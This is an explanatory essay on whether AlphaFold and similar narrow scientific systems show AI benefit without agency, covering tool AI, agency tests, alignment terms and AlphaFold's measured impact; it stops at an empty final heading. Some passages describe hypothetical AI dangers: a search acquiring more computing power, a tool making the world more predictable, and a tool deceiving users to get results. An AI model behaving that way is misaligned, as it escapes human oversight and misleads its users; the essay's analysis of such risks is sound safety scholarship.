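# Narrow Scientific AI Such as AlphaFold as Evidence of Benefit Without General Agency

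## What is AlphaFold supposed to show about AI without agency?

AlphaFold, built by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, the famous 2020 version. AlphaFold does only this one job. It doesn't send emails or run experiments, and it has no evident goals of its own, yet biologists all over the world use it. Writers on AI therefore often cite it as evidence that AI can do a great deal of good without being an agent. An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world and would choose differently if those effects changed.

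Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence was hard because an average protein could in principle take roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many to check one by one. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, explain that structural biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over three or four decades, using expensive equipment, and that these were just about enough to train a neural network to learn which shapes are plausible for which sequences. The trained system, AlphaFold, predicts a structure in seconds. Over about a year, DeepMind ran it on some 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, and put the results in a free database.

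People who cite AlphaFold usually also cite AI weather models and AI searches for new materials. The weather models learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so they produce forecasts with far less computation than physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion. The materials searches propose crystals that nobody has made and predict which would be stable, so that chemists have a shorter list to try. Hassabis counts weather and material design among the problems that resemble protein folding.

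### Google Maps and the origin of "tool AI"

The argument is older than AlphaFold. Its best-known source is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to take on most kinds of intellectual task, would be an agent with a goal to maximise.

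Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal of getting the driver to follow its route, so it has no incentive to trick anyone. Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to a person, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Programmers can build a tool whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, could play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or list its top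 answers with a score for each.

The idea had come up a year earlier in an exchange between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The 2012 post made the idea well known and drew immediate criticism. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, the forum that hosted the debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading researcher, listed several ways in which a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

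Some of the plainer objections came from commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One pointed out that driving directions are easy to check, whereas the most valuable output of a very capable system would be large, complicated plans that people follow without fully understanding them, so human review would provide little protection. Another, a systems administrator, described writing scripts that answer a question and then, once they had proved reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of this second objection, that people would build agents to gain power quickly, and argued that it called for security measures against reckless people.

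Karnofsky proposed a *general* system that would run as a tool, which he called "tool-AGI". He thought it could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. AlphaFold is also a tool, but a very narrow one.

### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Developers build and train a narrow system for one kind of task, while a general system can take on most kinds of intellectual task. Tool AI gives people answers or predictions and leaves them to decide what to do, whereas an agent chooses actions itself. These two distinctions are independent, so a system can be a narrow tool, a narrow agent, a general tool or a general agent.

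| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go |
| **General** | A language model that only answers questions | A 2026 language-model agent that takes a task, a web browser and a user's accounts and works through the steps itself |

People often forget that a narrow system can have agency, as AlphaGo did. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four games to one. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024) treats the match as a stepping stone to the scientific work. AlphaGo first learned from human games which moves are plausible. It then searched ahead through the positions that might follow each of them and played the move most likely to end in a win. If the likely replies had been different, the search would have returned a different move. In the second game it played the now famous Move 37 where a Go teacher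 would have told a pupil never to play, and a hundred or more moves later the stone was exactly where it was needed. AlphaGo was choosing actions for their effects, though only on a board of 361 points. AlphaFold's output, by contrast, leaves the protein unchanged. Formal tests for agency examine this contrast more rigorously, but the rough version is enough to classify the two systems here.

The bottom row is less stable. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* does not count a standard chatbot as an agent, because it lacks an overarching goal and the external tools to pursue one. If the same underlying model is given a browser, a long task and permission to proceed, it moves one cell to the right. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) notes that software that pursues goals is an old idea; language models added the prospect of general-purpose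 agents.

All these boundaries are matters of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four separate dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026). A highly capable agent can also have little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of one that must consult its user before every action.

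AlphaFold sits diagonally opposite the general agent in the grid because it is both narrow and not an agent, so its good record alone can't show which of these differences explains that record. AlphaGo was an agent, and it harmed no one either. Perhaps a system that can affect only a board game, or only a database of protein shapes, is safe mainly because it is narrow, and agency has little to do with it. Defending Karnofsky's tool-AGI requires evidence from the bottom-left cell, about systems that are general but not agents, and AlphaFold doesn't provide it because it is narrow.

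### Good effects and good intentions

Much of the interest in AlphaFold comes from a debate about what "alignment" means. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano defined *intent alignment* as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. The stereotypical failure is a system that works against what humanity wants, for instance by filling the future with paperclips.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes between a system's intentions and its results. An agent has *impact alignment* if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. More broadly, the term means that a system's actual effects are good, whatever it is or is not trying to do. *Capability robustness* means that a system keeps performing well in conditions unlike those of its training. An assistant that books the wrong hospital while trying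 to help has intent alignment but has failed on capability.

Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher behind these definitions, links the three by an implication:

intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* argues that a system will do the right thing if it is trying to and remains good at it in unfamiliar conditions, a property called capability robustness. One reviewer doubted this, asking in what sense a well-meaning and skilled AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous machine lacks capability robustness. More important for AlphaFold, Hubinger says explicitly that the converse need not hold, so a system may have good effects without meeting both conditions.

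AlphaFold appears to be a case of impact alignment without intent alignment. Its effects are good, but if it has no goals, it is not trying to do what biologists want or anything else. Its training objective, the score that training pushed it to improve, rewarded accurate structures, but a trained system need not pursue the score used to train it.

How surprising this is depends on what one means by "trying". Hubinger infers a system's objective from its behaviour. Karnofsky had already noted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. For AlphaFold, the result would be something like "return accurate structures", an aim that would do little harm if a system pursued it perfectly. On that reading AlphaFold has intent alignment, but in a trivial and uninformative sense. Christiano's wording asks whether the system is really trying, a question that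 does not apply to AlphaFold. Capability robustness matters on either reading, because a wrong structure for an unusual protein can mislead a laboratory even if the software has no harmful aim.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who cite AlphaFold in arguments about the future of AI may have any of three claims in mind.

The *existence claim* holds that some large benefits have come from AI without agency. One well-documented case would establish it, but the benefit has to be counterfactual, meaning good that would not have happened without the system. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than three million researchers use AlphaFold. That count is evidence that AlphaFold is useful, but it doesn't measure the counterfactual benefit.

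The *repeatability claim* holds that many other problems can be solved the same way. Hassabis clearly believes this. He presents AlphaFold as a proof of concept and lists fusion energy and fundamental mathematics among similar problems. But AlphaFold had 150,000 solved examples to learn from, produced by decades of other people's work, and one success under such conditions does not show how many other fields have them. Weather and materials matter to the argument mainly as second and third tests of the claim.

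The much bolder *replacement claim* holds that narrow systems without agency could supply most of what people hope to get from general agents. AlphaFold's critics can easily challenge this claim. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the AI world sees AlphaFold as "almost hopelessly narrow" because it models proteins and not much else, cannot carry out research and makes no breakthroughs of its own. The policy question depends largely on this third claim. If it is true, a society could decline to build general agents and give up rather little. If only the first two are true, declining may still be wise, but it would mean losing some benefits, and advocates of restraint such as the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues for tool AI, have to show that the loss is justified.

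The slide from the first claim to the third is easy to make and hard to notice, because the same example illustrates both.

### "More things like AlphaFold"

The best-known recent statement of the idea comes from Hassabis, whose company made AlphaFold. He told *The Guardian* in 2025 that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." In April 2026, the video journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him on her series Huge Conversations and asked what the world had gained and lost by not taking that approach.

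In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis told Abram that he would have liked the world's best scientists to build AGI together, in a collaboration like the particle physics laboratory CERN, and to understand each step before taking the next. He said this might have taken a decade or two longer, but people could have benefited in the meantime from many narrow systems like AlphaFold, which might have produced cures for cancer, new energy sources or new materials.

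It did not happen, he said, because language turned out to be easier for machines than anyone had expected, and ChatGPT's success set off a commercial race. He saw some benefits in this outcome: progress is faster, the public can use systems only a few months behind the laboratories' best, and millions of users expose faults that no internal test would find. But he is also uneasy about where the race leads. One of his two large worries is that AI systems will get out of control as they grow more autonomous, and in June 2026 he was warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, as Stanford GSB (2026) reported.

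Hassabis still wants to build general AI. His Nobel lecture describes the DeepMind of 2010 as "a research lab to build AGI", and in 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and hopes that it will come up with new conjectures and new physics, which AlphaFold cannot do. He accepts the existence and repeatability claims, but his ambitions make little sense if the replacement claim is true. He saw narrow systems as a way for people to benefit from AI during a long wait for AGI. Those systems would have used the general algorithms that researchers were developing for AGI, so his plan gives no assurance that systems like AlphaFold would keep being developed if work on general AI stopped.

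## Do AlphaFold and similar systems have goals?

So far, the claim that AlphaFold has no goals rests on its visible behavior, which is to return a structure and stop. That is weak evidence, since AlphaGo also visibly did nothing but return moves. Better evidence has to come from how AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a structure, and from what would make it return a different one.

### One prediction, step by step

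A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. The user gives AlphaFold the chain as a string of letters, one per residue. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how ordinary search programs then compare the string with databases of known sequences to find its relatives, such as versions of the same protein in other species. One of these databases, which the team built, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up the relatives in a grid called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each relative and a column for each residue. They also fetch a few structures of similar proteins, if there are any, from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures determined by experiment.

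The relatives matter because evolution leaves traces of the folded shape. Suppose an alignment of four relatives has these entries in three of its columns:

| | Residue 12 | Residue 30 | Residue 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative 1** | lysine (+) | alanine | glutamate (−) |
| **Relative 2** | lysine (+) | serine | glutamate (−) |
| **Relative 3** | glutamate (−) | alanine | lysine (+) |
| **Relative 4** | glutamate (−) | serine | lysine (+) |

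Lysine carries a positive charge and glutamate a negative one. Residues 12 and 47 both vary but always have opposite charges, probably because they touch in the folded protein. If a mutation flipped the charge of only one, the two like charges would repel and weaken the fold, so natural selection would favour a second mutation that restored the attraction. Residue 30 varies independently of residue 12, so there is no evidence here that those two touch.

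A standard measure of such dependence is mutual information:

I = Σ p(a,b) × log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

p(a,b) is the share of relatives with amino acid a in one column and b in the other. For residues 12 and 47, two combinations occur, each in half the relatives, so I = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. For residues 12 and 30, all four combinations occur equally often, so every logarithm is log₂(1) = 0 and I = 0.

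Four relatives would prove nothing in practice. They might share mutations only because they descend from the same ancestor, and two residues can vary together because both touch a third. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. Older programs computed statistics like this one and turned them into a contact map, a chart of which residues touch. AlphaFold has no such formula built in. During training, the programmers hid some letters of each alignment and had the network fill them in, so it learned its own ways of detecting dependence. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes the result as a generalised contact map, with a list of numbers for each pair of residues instead of one.

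The Evoformer, the part of the network that does this work, has 48 blocks in a row. Each block updates two grids, one for the alignment and one for the pairs. To update the entry for residues 12 and 47, a block combines those two columns in every row and adds up the results, much like the count of combinations in the example above. It then uses the pairs to correct one another. If residue 12 lies 6 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from residue 47, and residue 47 lies 7 Å from residue 60, then residues 12 and 60 can be at most 13 Å apart. The designers therefore arranged the pair updates in triangles, so that the entries for two sides help to set the third. The pair grid also affects how the next block weighs the alignment.

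A second part, the structure module, places the atoms. It represents each residue as a small rigid triangle. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains that all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then moves and rotates them into position over eight rounds. The chain may break during these rounds, which lets every region move at once. The whole network then normally runs three more times, each time with its previous output as an extra input. Finally, a short physics calculation corrects impossible bond angles and clashes between atoms.

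AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it would match an experiment. Jumper and colleagues checked these scores on 10,795 protein chains added to the Protein Data Bank after the training data cutoff, and found a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. They ran five separately trained versions of AlphaFold on each protein and kept the most confident result. One version takes about a minute to process a protein of 384 residues on a single graphics processor.

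### The 2020 blind test, and structure prediction since

The accuracy claims rest on an unusually good test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years since 1994, CASP has collected proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out but not yet published, so no team can tune its program to the answers. Teams receive the sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the experimental structures.

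In the CASP14 contest, held in 2020, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best method's was 2.8 Å. The error is the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of the chain's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports the organisers' summed scores, which were 244.0 for AlphaFold and 92.1 for the runner-up, BAKER. AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å across 3,144 newer chains that had no close match in its training data. That figure is for whole chains, which are harder to get right than the separate domains that CASP scored.

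Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that predictions for single proteins barely improved between 2022 and 2024, probably because they already match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that at least one team got the overall fold right for every protein in the 2024 CASP round. Groups of proteins bound together remain harder to predict, especially antibodies attached to their targets. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the Protein Data Bank holds too few RNA structures to learn from.

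AlphaFold now has many rivals. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, an open-source model from the research institute Biohub that has predicted 1.1 billion structures. Biohub says it outperforms AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins bound together. At CASP17, held in Rome in late 2026, a joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), the team's software runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of their predictions.

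General systems can now predict protein structures too, but not as well. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked twelve leading coding agents to predict structures from the 2024 CASP round without any specialised neural network. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a similar structure was on file, but scored less than half as much when none was. *Calpha* (2026) joined a general language model to a specialised folding module, and the combination scored lower than a specialised folding model alone.

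### What training rewarded

AlphaFold learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018. For each example, the network produced a structure, a formula measured its error against the true one, and an algorithm adjusted the network's internal numbers, its weights, in whatever direction would have made the error smaller. The team repeated this about 10 million times over roughly a week, then refined the network for four more days. The main part of the training objective was the *frame-aligned point error*:

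error = average, over every residue k and atom i, of min( c, |xᵢₖ − yᵢₖ| )

To compute it, we line up the predicted and true structures so that residue k coincides in both. After this alignment, xᵢₖ is the predicted position of atom i and yᵢₖ is its true position. The cap c keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Smaller terms rewarded correct distances between pairs, correct guesses at the hidden letters and accurate confidence scores.

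Computing this error requires knowing the true structure. When a biologist submits a protein that nobody has solved, AlphaFold therefore cannot calculate the error, let alone act to reduce it. Its weights also no longer change. The objective shaped the network during training but plays no part in later predictions.

The objective also differs a little from what biologists want. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. For example, some proteins fold properly only around haem, an iron-containing molecule. AlphaFold can place the atoms of such a protein correctly even though its input doesn't include haem, because experimenters usually determined the structures of similar proteins with the haem in place.

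None of this rules out that training could produce a system with goals. One commenter on *superintelligence 16 tool ais*, a reading-group discussion of tool AI, points out that a search through possible programs may find one that is itself an agent, with aims different from the score used to select it. Reading AlphaFold's weights can't settle the question either, because researchers still can't fully explain why the network works so well, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes.

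There is partial evidence about whether AlphaFold has goals. Jumper and colleagues attached a separate structure module to each of the network's 48 blocks, which gave them 192 snapshots of the developing structure over four passes. For one easy protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged pieces for many blocks before settling. So AlphaFold does something like a search over ways to arrange one protein. The modules could output only structures, however, so the snapshots can't rule out hidden goals. The stronger reason to doubt such goals is that no training score depended on what happened after AlphaFold returned its coordinates, so a network that planned for later effects would have gained no advantage.

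### Two tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that ignores how a system works internally. On his *intentional stance*, a system is an agent if treating it as trying to achieve something is a useful way to understand its behaviour. AlphaFold seems to pass at first, because we can predict its output rather well by assuming that it is trying to return accurate structures.

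But Dennett also described a *design stance*, which predicts what a thing will do from what its makers built it to do, and for AlphaFold this works at least as well. The two stances lead to different expectations about AlphaFold's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues discuss a piece of a bird-virus protein that experimenters had cut short. In the experiment, the loose end folded back against the rest, but most entrants, the majority of whom used some version of AlphaFold, predicted a long helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the methods overlooked the effect of the cut. Knowing that AlphaFold reproduces patterns from evolution and the Protein Data Bank gives us a reason to expect this mistake, since the shortened piece does not exist in nature. Assuming that AlphaFold aims at the molecule's true shape does not, and adding that it tried and failed would not improve the prediction.

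*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test, which underlies the definition of an agent used here. The test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but it slips and ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this. The odds reverse, so the mouse goes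 left. Next, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by carrying it to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been adapting because its choice affected whether it got the cheese.

That last check matters for AlphaFold because its output responds to some changes in the world. If biologists add related sequences to a database, the alignment changes and the prediction may change too. But the prediction would change in the same way if nobody ever used it. If laboratories began to destroy every sample for which AlphaFold predicted a certain shape, the same sequence and databases would still produce the same coordinates. By this test, the finished AlphaFold is not an agent.

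Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this. They therefore count a thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, and they think this wider view is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour. AlphaFold meets this wider test in a limited sense. If its engineers had changed the error formula, training would have produced a different network, so AlphaFold and its training together adapted to how outputs affected a score.

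AlphaFold and similar systems did not adapt to how their outputs affected proteins or people, because in ordinary training the right answers existed before the network made its predictions, and no prediction could change them. One training step comes closest to an exception. An early version of AlphaFold predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team used the results to train the final version, but the early version was not rewarded for its effect on the final one.

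Kenton and colleagues also show how a system scored only on predictions could end up steering people. Some researchers had proposed a content recommender whose score would come from a *model* of a user's clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not raise its score. But if engineers build that model from records of how people behaved after seeing recommendations, the way recommendations change people affects the model and, through it, the recommender's policy. AlphaFold's predictions influence people too. In the 2024 CASP round, for example, an assessor used computed structures to suggest improvements to three experimental ones. AlphaFold would begin to resemble the recommender only if engineers retrained it on a score that depended on how biologists responded to its output.

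*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the verdict of *Discovering Agents* can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram, so that of two versions of essentially the same model, only one contains an agent. It instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, measured by how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. This suits AlphaFold because the answer then depends on the goal. Assuming that AlphaFold pursues accurate coordinates predicts a good deal of its behaviour, and assuming that it also pursues any effect on laboratories, patients or its own future adds nothing to the prediction.

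### AlphaGo and the plasma controller

AlphaGo is a clearer case of agency because it searches while it plays. Suppose a programmer changed the rule used in the search so that the player with less territory wins. AlphaGo would start to choose different moves without retraining, although the networks that help it judge positions would still reflect the old rule.

The question is harder to answer for the plasma controller that Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described in *Nature* in 2022. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a magnetic field that needs constant adjustment. The team trained a neural network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. They then connected the network to a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils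 thousands of times a second and held the plasma in the shapes the team specified.

The network's weights did not change during these runs. If someone had reversed the coils' wiring, the network would have kept issuing commands suited to the old wiring and lost control of the plasma. Strictly, the finished controller is no more an agent than a thermostat is, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. But its training differed from AlphaFold's. Each command in the simulator changed the plasma, the changed plasma produced new measurements, and training favoured commands whose later results were good. Training with different coils would have produced a different controller. The controller and its training together were therefore directed at the state of a plasma, not only at a score as AlphaFold and its training were.

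The controller is therefore a narrow agent on the wider view, and AlphaGo is one on both views. The controller's reach was narrow, like AlphaGo's, because it could affect only a set of magnets and the plasma they held.

### Bostrom's objection: a search can find what nobody asked for

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that calling a system a tool may not make it safe. A powerful tool would probably solve problems by searching a huge number of possible solutions for one that meets the user's criterion. That criterion rarely includes everything people care about. A weak search finds solutions much like those a person would have thought of, so the omissions seldom matter. A strong search also finds strange solutions, including some that meet the criterion by harmful means. In one example Bostrom cites, an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillating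 circuit instead produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

He also worried that a sophisticated enough search might plan how to search better, for example by acquiring more computing power, and so do harm before it returned any answer. One participant in the reading group summed up the argument as the view that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. *Tools versus agents* adds that a very capable tool might need goals at some stage of its development, keep fragments of them, and pursue these through the people who follow its advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among Bostrom's concerns the danger that a question-answering system could make its job easier by making the world more predictable.

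The reading-group post itself contains a good reply. A tool that describes the consequences of a user's plan must find a suitable answer among a vast number of possible ones, but it selects that answer for its accuracy, not for its effect on the world. It may not even search in the ordinary sense, since it could transform the input into an output step by step.

AlphaFold fits this reply closely. It returns coordinates, which contain no plan to carry out. The number of blocks and passes is fixed in advance, so it cannot seek more computing power for a difficult protein. A more powerful AlphaFold would only make the coordinates more accurate, and for most single proteins they are already about as accurate as experiments can measure.

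Molecular design is different because the system chooses its outputs for their predicted effects, even if the predictor inside it is as free of goals as AlphaFold. In a typical design loop, one program proposes thousands of molecules, a predictor scores each on some property, such as how tightly it would bind to a protein involved in a disease, and the loop keeps the best, varies them and repeats. If the designers give the loop a different target, it returns a different molecule. Callaway and Naddaf report that Biohub used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that attach to targets involved in cancer and immune disorders, and that a high proportion worked in the laboratory. Like Karnofsky's tool, though, a design loop leaves the next step to a person, in this case a chemist.

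Bostrom's objection is strong here. The criterion "binds tightly to this protein" doesn't rule out molecules that also bind to something in the heart. A second problem is that the top-scoring candidate is often one whose score is too high, and searching harder makes this worse. If a thousand molecules were equally good and the scorer's errors followed a bell curve, the top score would be too high by a little over three standard deviations on average.

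In structure prediction, scoring already seems to be the weak point. The organisers of the 2024 CASP round gave entrants about 8,000 ready-made candidate structures for many of the proteins, but this generally did not bring predictions closer to the experimental structures. Yuan and colleagues call ranking candidates a persistent weakness of most teams. Zheng found that when a coding agent made two attempts at a structure, two standard physics-based scores were barely better than chance at picking the better attempt.

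Still, a bad molecule is a limited kind of harmful answer, because it includes no steps for avoiding detection and no argument to persuade a chemist to make it. The reading-group post usefully distinguishes a tool that searches for a plan that would work from one that searches for words that would persuade the user to act. Only the second tool can get better results by deceiving the user. A design loop scores the molecule, not the chemist's reaction, so laboratory tests have a fair chance of exposing its mistakes. A person can also deliberately ask for a poison, but that danger comes from the person's goals.

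The protection weakens as the range of possible outputs grows. *AgentFold* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that design folding networks by proposing changes to the networks' code, running the new versions, recovering from failures and building on whatever scores well. The resulting network only predicts structures, but the agents write and run programs to produce it, and programs can do many other things. Bostrom's worry about what a search might do before it returns an answer therefore applies far more to these agents than to AlphaFold.

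## How much good has AlphaFold done?

Most figures quoted about AlphaFold measure how widely scientists use it. The free database opened in July 2021 with 365,000 structures, including those of nearly all human proteins, and grew to 200 million a year later. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the first five years, reports three million users in more than 190 countries, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that three million researchers use AlphaFold every day, but his company's figure of three million counts everyone who has ever used it.

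The retrospective also credits AlphaFold with contributing to the methods of more than 200,000 papers. That estimate appears to come from the Innovation Growth Lab study *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which found only about 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold directly. Most of the others cite papers that cite it. Even direct citations are an imperfect measure of benefit, because many citations of the main AlphaFold paper come from people building similar programs, as the economists Hill and Stein (2026) note in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Counts of database visits also don't distinguish a visit that saved a biologist a year of work from one made out of brief curiosity.

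### A billion years of research

Admirers often credit AlphaFold with saving up to a billion years of research. Hassabis and colleagues are a little more cautious and write of "hundreds of millions of years" of experiments. A simple multiplication gives both figures, if one experimental structure takes between one and five years:

200 million structures × 1 year = 200 million years

200 million structures × 5 years = 1 billion years

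Predicting 200 million structures with AlphaFold did not save the cost of finding them by experiment, because experimenters could not have found that many. Hill and Stein put the cost of a structure at around $100,000 or more, so the full set would cost at least $20 trillion. The Protein Data Bank holds about 250,000 structures and grows by about 10 per cent a year, or roughly 25,000 structures, many of them for proteins already solved. At that pace, 200 million structures would take 8,000 years.

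So experimenters could have been expected to add about 125,000 structures in the five years after AlphaFold's release. Even if each would have taken five years and AlphaFold made them all unnecessary, it would have saved 625,000 years of work, less than a thousandth of the billion.

Researchers had no immediate need for most of the 200 million structures, either. Hill and Stein examined about 547,000 proteins that expert curators had selected as especially important. Between 2017 and 2024, the curators found papers on anything besides structure for only 14 per cent of these proteins.

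Predicting every structure is useful because nobody has to know in advance which ones will matter. Hill and Stein give the example of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory had shown that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but could not explain how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold then supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea.

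The benefit of AlphaFold in a case like this is that one discovery came sooner than it otherwise would have. The discovery would probably have happened eventually without AlphaFold, because other groups were working on structure prediction and one of them would presumably have reached similar accuracy.

### Experiments since 2021

AlphaFold does not seem to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 protein structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid virus, and found that the quarterly count did not fall after July 2021, when AlphaFold came out. Researchers were not merely finishing old projects, since they had collected the data for over 60 per cent of the latest deposits after AlphaFold's release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing this work at about the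 same rate.

There is little sign overall that experimenters moved instead to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they solved dropped by about one point out of 100. In a 2026 working paper that Hill and Stein cite, however, Jerry Qian did find such a move within narrow classes of proteins.

Hill and Stein consider two explanations for why structural biologists still do slow and expensive experiments. Biologists may prefer the work they trained for, in which case some of the new experiments add little and AlphaFold could be saving more effort than it does. Or the predictions may not be good enough to use on their own. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, and estimated that around 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully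 out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein in its default state, whereas an experiment can capture it bound to a drug or another protein. Hill and Stein lean towards the view that predicted and experimental structures complement each other, but they warn that this may change as predictions improve.

AlphaFold did change how the experiments work. About three quarters of the structures in the sample came from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and record the pattern they make, then work out the structure from it. The easiest way to do this last step is *molecular replacement*, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a template. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30 per cent of their sequence. Before AlphaFold, researchers with a very unusual protein often had no template.

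A predicted structure can serve as the template for molecular replacement when no similar protein has been solved. Hill and Stein grouped crystal structures by how closely each protein resembled the nearest one already solved. For proteins that resembled none, the share solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release, from just under 50 per cent. It rose by 12 points for proteins that shared up to a third of their sequence with a solved one, and by only five to seven points for close relatives, where nearly everyone already used the method. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the templates that researchers named for proteins without a suitable solved relative.

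This is convincing evidence of a counterfactual benefit, because the change began just after the release and was largest where templates had been missing. The benefit is modest, though, because AlphaFold made one step of an experiment easier and researchers still had to grow the crystal.

### Research on proteins that had no structure

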